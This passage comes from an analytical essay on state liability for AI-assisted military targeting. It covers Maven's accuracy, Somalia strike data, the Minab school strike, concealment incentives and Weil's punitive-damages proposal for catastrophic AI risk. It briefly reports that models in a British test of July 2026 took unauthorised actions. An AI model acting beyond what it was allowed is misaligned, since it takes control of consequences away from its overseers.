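In a government, the official who decides about the test rarely pays for the accident. Let s be the share of each dollar of compensation that the decision-makers feel as a loss. Under strict liability, they run the test only if s × $150,000 exceeds $100,000, so s must be above two thirds. If they feel only a tenth of each dollar, the test is worth $15,000 to them and they skip it.

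Negligence does better here if courts can always recognise carelessness. Officials are then liable for the full $200,000 of expected harm if they skip the test and for nothing if they run it, so they will run the $100,000 test if they feel more than half of each dollar of liability. But if families can prove carelessness only one time in four, expected liability falls to $50,000, and officials skip the test even if they feel every dollar.

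There is good evidence that s is close to zero for individuals. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) examines who pays when American police officers lose civil rights cases, using data from 44 large jurisdictions and 37 smaller ones from 2006 to 2011. Officers contributed 0.02 per cent of the more than $730 million paid out in the large jurisdictions and nothing in the smaller ones.

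Police departments may bear more of the cost than their officers. In later research on 100 jurisdictions, Joanna Schwartz found that some paid from the police budget and others from a central fund. Most payments in lawsuits against the US government come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation at the Treasury, and the agency that caused the harm usually does not have to repay it. A 2002 law does require agencies to reimburse the fund in discrimination and whistleblower cases.

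Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, argues that governments respond to political incentives rather than market ones. Damages reduce a company's profit, which its owners care about, but a government pays damages with taxpayers' money, and officials care only if voters or powerful groups do. Levinson finds that the usual efficiency arguments often favour withholding compensation, and that the moral arguments for paying it are contestable. Compensation might even make a harmful programme easier to continue, because people who receive it may complain less.

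Some scholars reply that payouts themselves hurt governments politically, because they take money from programmes that voters like and let opponents campaign on the waste. This argument is good where the sums are large compared with the budget, as they can be for a small town, but weak for an army. Paying for all the deaths at Minab at the Iran Air rates would cost about $28.8 million, roughly the price of a dozen Tomahawk missiles.

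Another reply is that lawsuits bring out information. Through lawsuits, some American police departments have learned of misconduct that their own reports had missed. A compensation office that paid claims without examining the facts would lose this benefit.

Levinson's argument is also much less reassuring for foreigners than for citizens. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal while most of the victims, who lived in the Netherlands, were still waiting for money. Families in Yemen or Iran cannot vote in American elections. If governments respond mainly to political pressure, these families have the least protection, and having to pay compensation out of the budget may be one of the few things that could influence the officials concerned.

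An army has some reason to avoid civilian deaths even if it pays no compensation. According to ProPublica, Stanley McChrystal, the retired general who commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, speaks of "insurgent math", in which each innocent death creates at least ten new enemies. If M is the dollar value officials place on this military and political harm, they run the test in the example when 1.5 per cent of (s × $10 million + M) exceeds $100,000. If they feel a tenth of each dollar (s = 0.1), M has to exceed about $5.7 million per accident. M might well be that high for a commander whose troops live among the population, but perhaps not for one whose troops are a thousand kilometres away.

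A state could also raise s deliberately. Congress could require the Pentagon to repay the Treasury for compensation paid over mistaken strikes, as agencies already do for discrimination claims, and to take the money from the command that approved the strikes. Because the command would have to give up other spending, this would be a stronger incentive than a larger payment from the Treasury, provided Congress did not refill the command's budget afterwards.

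### A rule for AI alone

If states must compensate only for accidents involving AI, a state can save money by choosing the more dangerous option. Suppose human analysts and an AI system could each plan the same mission at the same cost, but the analysts' mistakes cause $80,000 of expected harm and the AI system's cause $50,000. Under a rule for AI alone, the state expects to pay $50,000 in compensation if it uses the AI system and nothing if it uses the analysts, so it uses the analysts. Civilians then suffer $30,000 more in expected harm and receive no compensation. Under a rule that covers both, the AI system is cheaper and the state uses it.

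This distortion matters only where software is safer than people, and whether it is safer at targeting is far from settled. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Those figures date from 2024 or earlier and measure how well Maven recognised objects in images, not how many civilians died. Software may be better than people at other tasks, such as the detailed comparison of satellite images that experts described to Albergotti.

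Software with a lower error rate can also make more mistakes if it prepares more strikes. If analysts choose the wrong target in 2% of strikes and can prepare 100 strikes a month, they make two mistakes a month. Software with half their error rate that prepares 500 strikes a month makes five. A payment for every mistaken strike would reflect this increase, but a comparison of error rates or a rule about care would not.

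### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The only published before-and-after figures on AI targeting and civilian deaths come from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars has long tracked alleged American strikes there, and Shabibi used its records to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results:

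| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. If the earlier rate had continued, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly two thirds of the increase in total deaths therefore came from the larger number of strikes and one third from more deaths per strike.

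The figures do not show that Maven caused either change. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, and his administration relaxed the rules requiring commanders there to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The looser rules also applied during part of the "before" period, so the comparison does not fully separate the old policy from the new one.

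The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not. Early versions of Maven detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. Bot Mutiny notes that this figure may not apply to Somalia, because drone footage from there helped train the software.

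The data don't support the view that AI targeting made strikes safer for civilians in its first two years. They are also what one would expect if Maven, which was meant in part to find more targets, led to more strikes, though they are weaker evidence for that. Under a rule that required only reasonable care in each strike, the families of civilians killed by any extra strikes would have had no claim unless someone proved that a mistake was careless.

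### Catastrophes nobody could pay for

Some AI accidents could be so large that no government or company could compensate the victims, and compensation that will never be paid does not deter anyone. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that when a smaller accident shows the same kind of danger, courts should add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation, even if nobody acted maliciously. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it was still solvent and the courts still functioned.

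Suppose running a model carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that does $1 million of damage and a 1 in 1 million chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion. Ordinary damages for the smaller accident cost the developer $10,000 on average. The catastrophe adds $1 million of expected harm that the developer will never pay for. To make the developer pay for that risk, a court would have to add $100 million to the damages each time the smaller accident happened.

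Both the probability and the size of the catastrophe would be guesses. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the correct award would be $1 billion. The smaller accident must also have the same causes as the catastrophe. If an agent that deletes files has nothing in common with one that could disable a power grid, heavy damages for deleted files would push developers to prevent deletions without reducing the larger risk.

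Such awards would face legal obstacles in the United States. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation. The obstacles are greater for awards against governments, because the Federal Tort Claims Act bars punitive damages against the United States and the International Court of Justice has held that reparation between states must not be punitive.

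Weil's method would also have failed to penalise the tester in the British test of July 2026. The models' unauthorised actions were the kind of warning that should bring a penalty, but nobody suffered a loss that a court would compensate, so nobody had a claim to which punitive damages could be added.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, says that a main consideration in choosing between liability and safety regulation is whether the responsible party might be unable to pay in full or might never be sued. When the government runs the dangerous system, it is also the regulator, so a body outside the ministry concerned would have to set the rules for tests that could cause a catastrophe and have the power to stop them. A finance ministry could reinforce those rules by charging the agency's budget for every near miss, which would cover cases like the British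 one even without a victim.

### Hiding accidents

A state that has to pay for accidents has a reason to conceal them. Under negligence, it gains most by hiding how an accident happened, because a record of a skipped test can prove fault. Under strict liability, that record matters much less, and the state gains more by denying that its forces were involved or that civilians died.

American practice in Somalia suggests how a state could do this. In the first half of 2019, US Africa Command recorded seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, according to internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020). It acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year, and only two for more than a decade of operations. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts at least 207 American strikes in Somalia in President Trump's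 second term but warns that the true number may be higher, because the command no longer gives complete information in its press releases.

The Minab inquiry has been almost as opaque. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Six months later the Pentagon had still not published it. When Senator Mark Kelly asked how many civilians had been killed or injured in the war, Cooper declined to estimate. Spreading Justice's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths* reports that Cooper defended the cuts to his civilian-harm team, saying the nine people it had lost still worked on the problem in other roles.

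The Pentagon has kept these secrets while paying almost nothing, so liability is not their main cause, but higher payments could still increase concealment. Economists usually recommend raising damages as the chance of discovery falls. If only one accident in five is discovered, the state would pay five times the harm, or $50 million for an accident that causes $10 million in harm. But a larger penalty also gives the state more reason to hide the accident.

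Charging states less when they report their own accidents avoids this. The state would pay the ordinary $10 million if it reported the accident itself and more than $50 million if someone else uncovered it. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, a state that concealed the accident would expect to pay more than $10 million, so reporting would be cheaper. The scheme relies on outsiders who can uncover accidents, such as journalists, relatives and groups like Airwars, and on a tribunal that the state cannot ignore, but most wars today have neither.

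### Competition between armies

Governments may fear that liability would slow them down while their rivals paid nothing. Defence companies encourage that fear. According to Al-Monitor, a speaker at a recent Palantir event said a system that cuts the time needed to find and strike a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

In the worked example, strict liability adds $50,000 to the cost of a tested mission. A country defending itself against invasion values its important missions at far more than that, so it would still fly them. It would give up missions that were barely worth flying, which are also the ones that matter least in a race. Delay is usually the greater burden in war. If a test postpones a new system by three months while the enemy advances, the harm from that delay should be counted in x, and a careful army might reasonably skip the test. Liability would not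 change that decision if the delay did more harm than the accidents the test would prevent, but it would make the army compare the two.

Ukraine's drone makers have as much reason as anyone to automate everything. One Ukrainian developer said in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that the Minab school strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the same publication said it always left the final decision to strike to a human operator. Companies may describe their practice more favourably than soldiers at the front would, but these statements suggest that competition does not always make companies less careful.

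Some of the haste at Minab did not come from a rival. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* relays claims by CNN's sources that senior commanders approved target lists despite automated warnings that some of the intelligence was years out of date. They reportedly bypassed the warnings to "speed things up" in the first days of the war. This is hard to reconcile with reports that staff wrongly trusted Maven to catch old records, unless the warnings came from a different system. If the account is right, the military had already paid for the warning system and only needed to take the time to act on its alerts. The United States and Israel had chosen when to start the war, and the school was a fixed building that analysts could have checked weeks earlier.

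### Changes to American targeting after Minab

Central Command changed its targeting procedures after the strike, though it had not paid the families or accepted legal responsibility. Bloomberg reported the changes in September 2026, and The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* summarises them. The command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir changed the software in dozens of ways. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

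These changes support Levinson's view that governments respond to pressure other than damages. By September the strike had drawn worldwide press coverage, questions in Congress and an accusation of war crimes from a UN mission. According to O'Connor, President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November midterm elections. However, the targeting changes came before the elections, and voters were judging the whole war rather than this strike alone.

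This kind of pressure depends on public attention. Journalists around the world investigated the Minab strike. Few people noticed the 2019 attack on the Syrian farm worker Barakat and his friends, and Maven's role in it remained secret for about seven years. A fixed payment for every mistaken strike would cover cases like Barakat's, provided the military did not decide for itself whether the victims were civilians.

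The reforms also came after the deaths. The Pentagon had cut most of its civilian-harm specialists in 2025, when the savings were certain and any accident was hypothetical. A liability rule is supposed to influence such decisions by making officials weigh the expected cost of mistakes against the savings. At the Iran Air rates, the payment for a single accident like Minab would cover dozens of specialists for several years. But this would have influenced the 2025 decision only if the officials who made the cuts had expected the payment to come from their own budget.

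The new procedures also leave the original fault in place. Maven still cannot correct old entries in the military's main intelligence databases, and some defence officials told Bloomberg that they feared further errors. The same weakness led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. It paid China afterwards, but 27 years after the bombing it was still choosing targets from databases with old entries.
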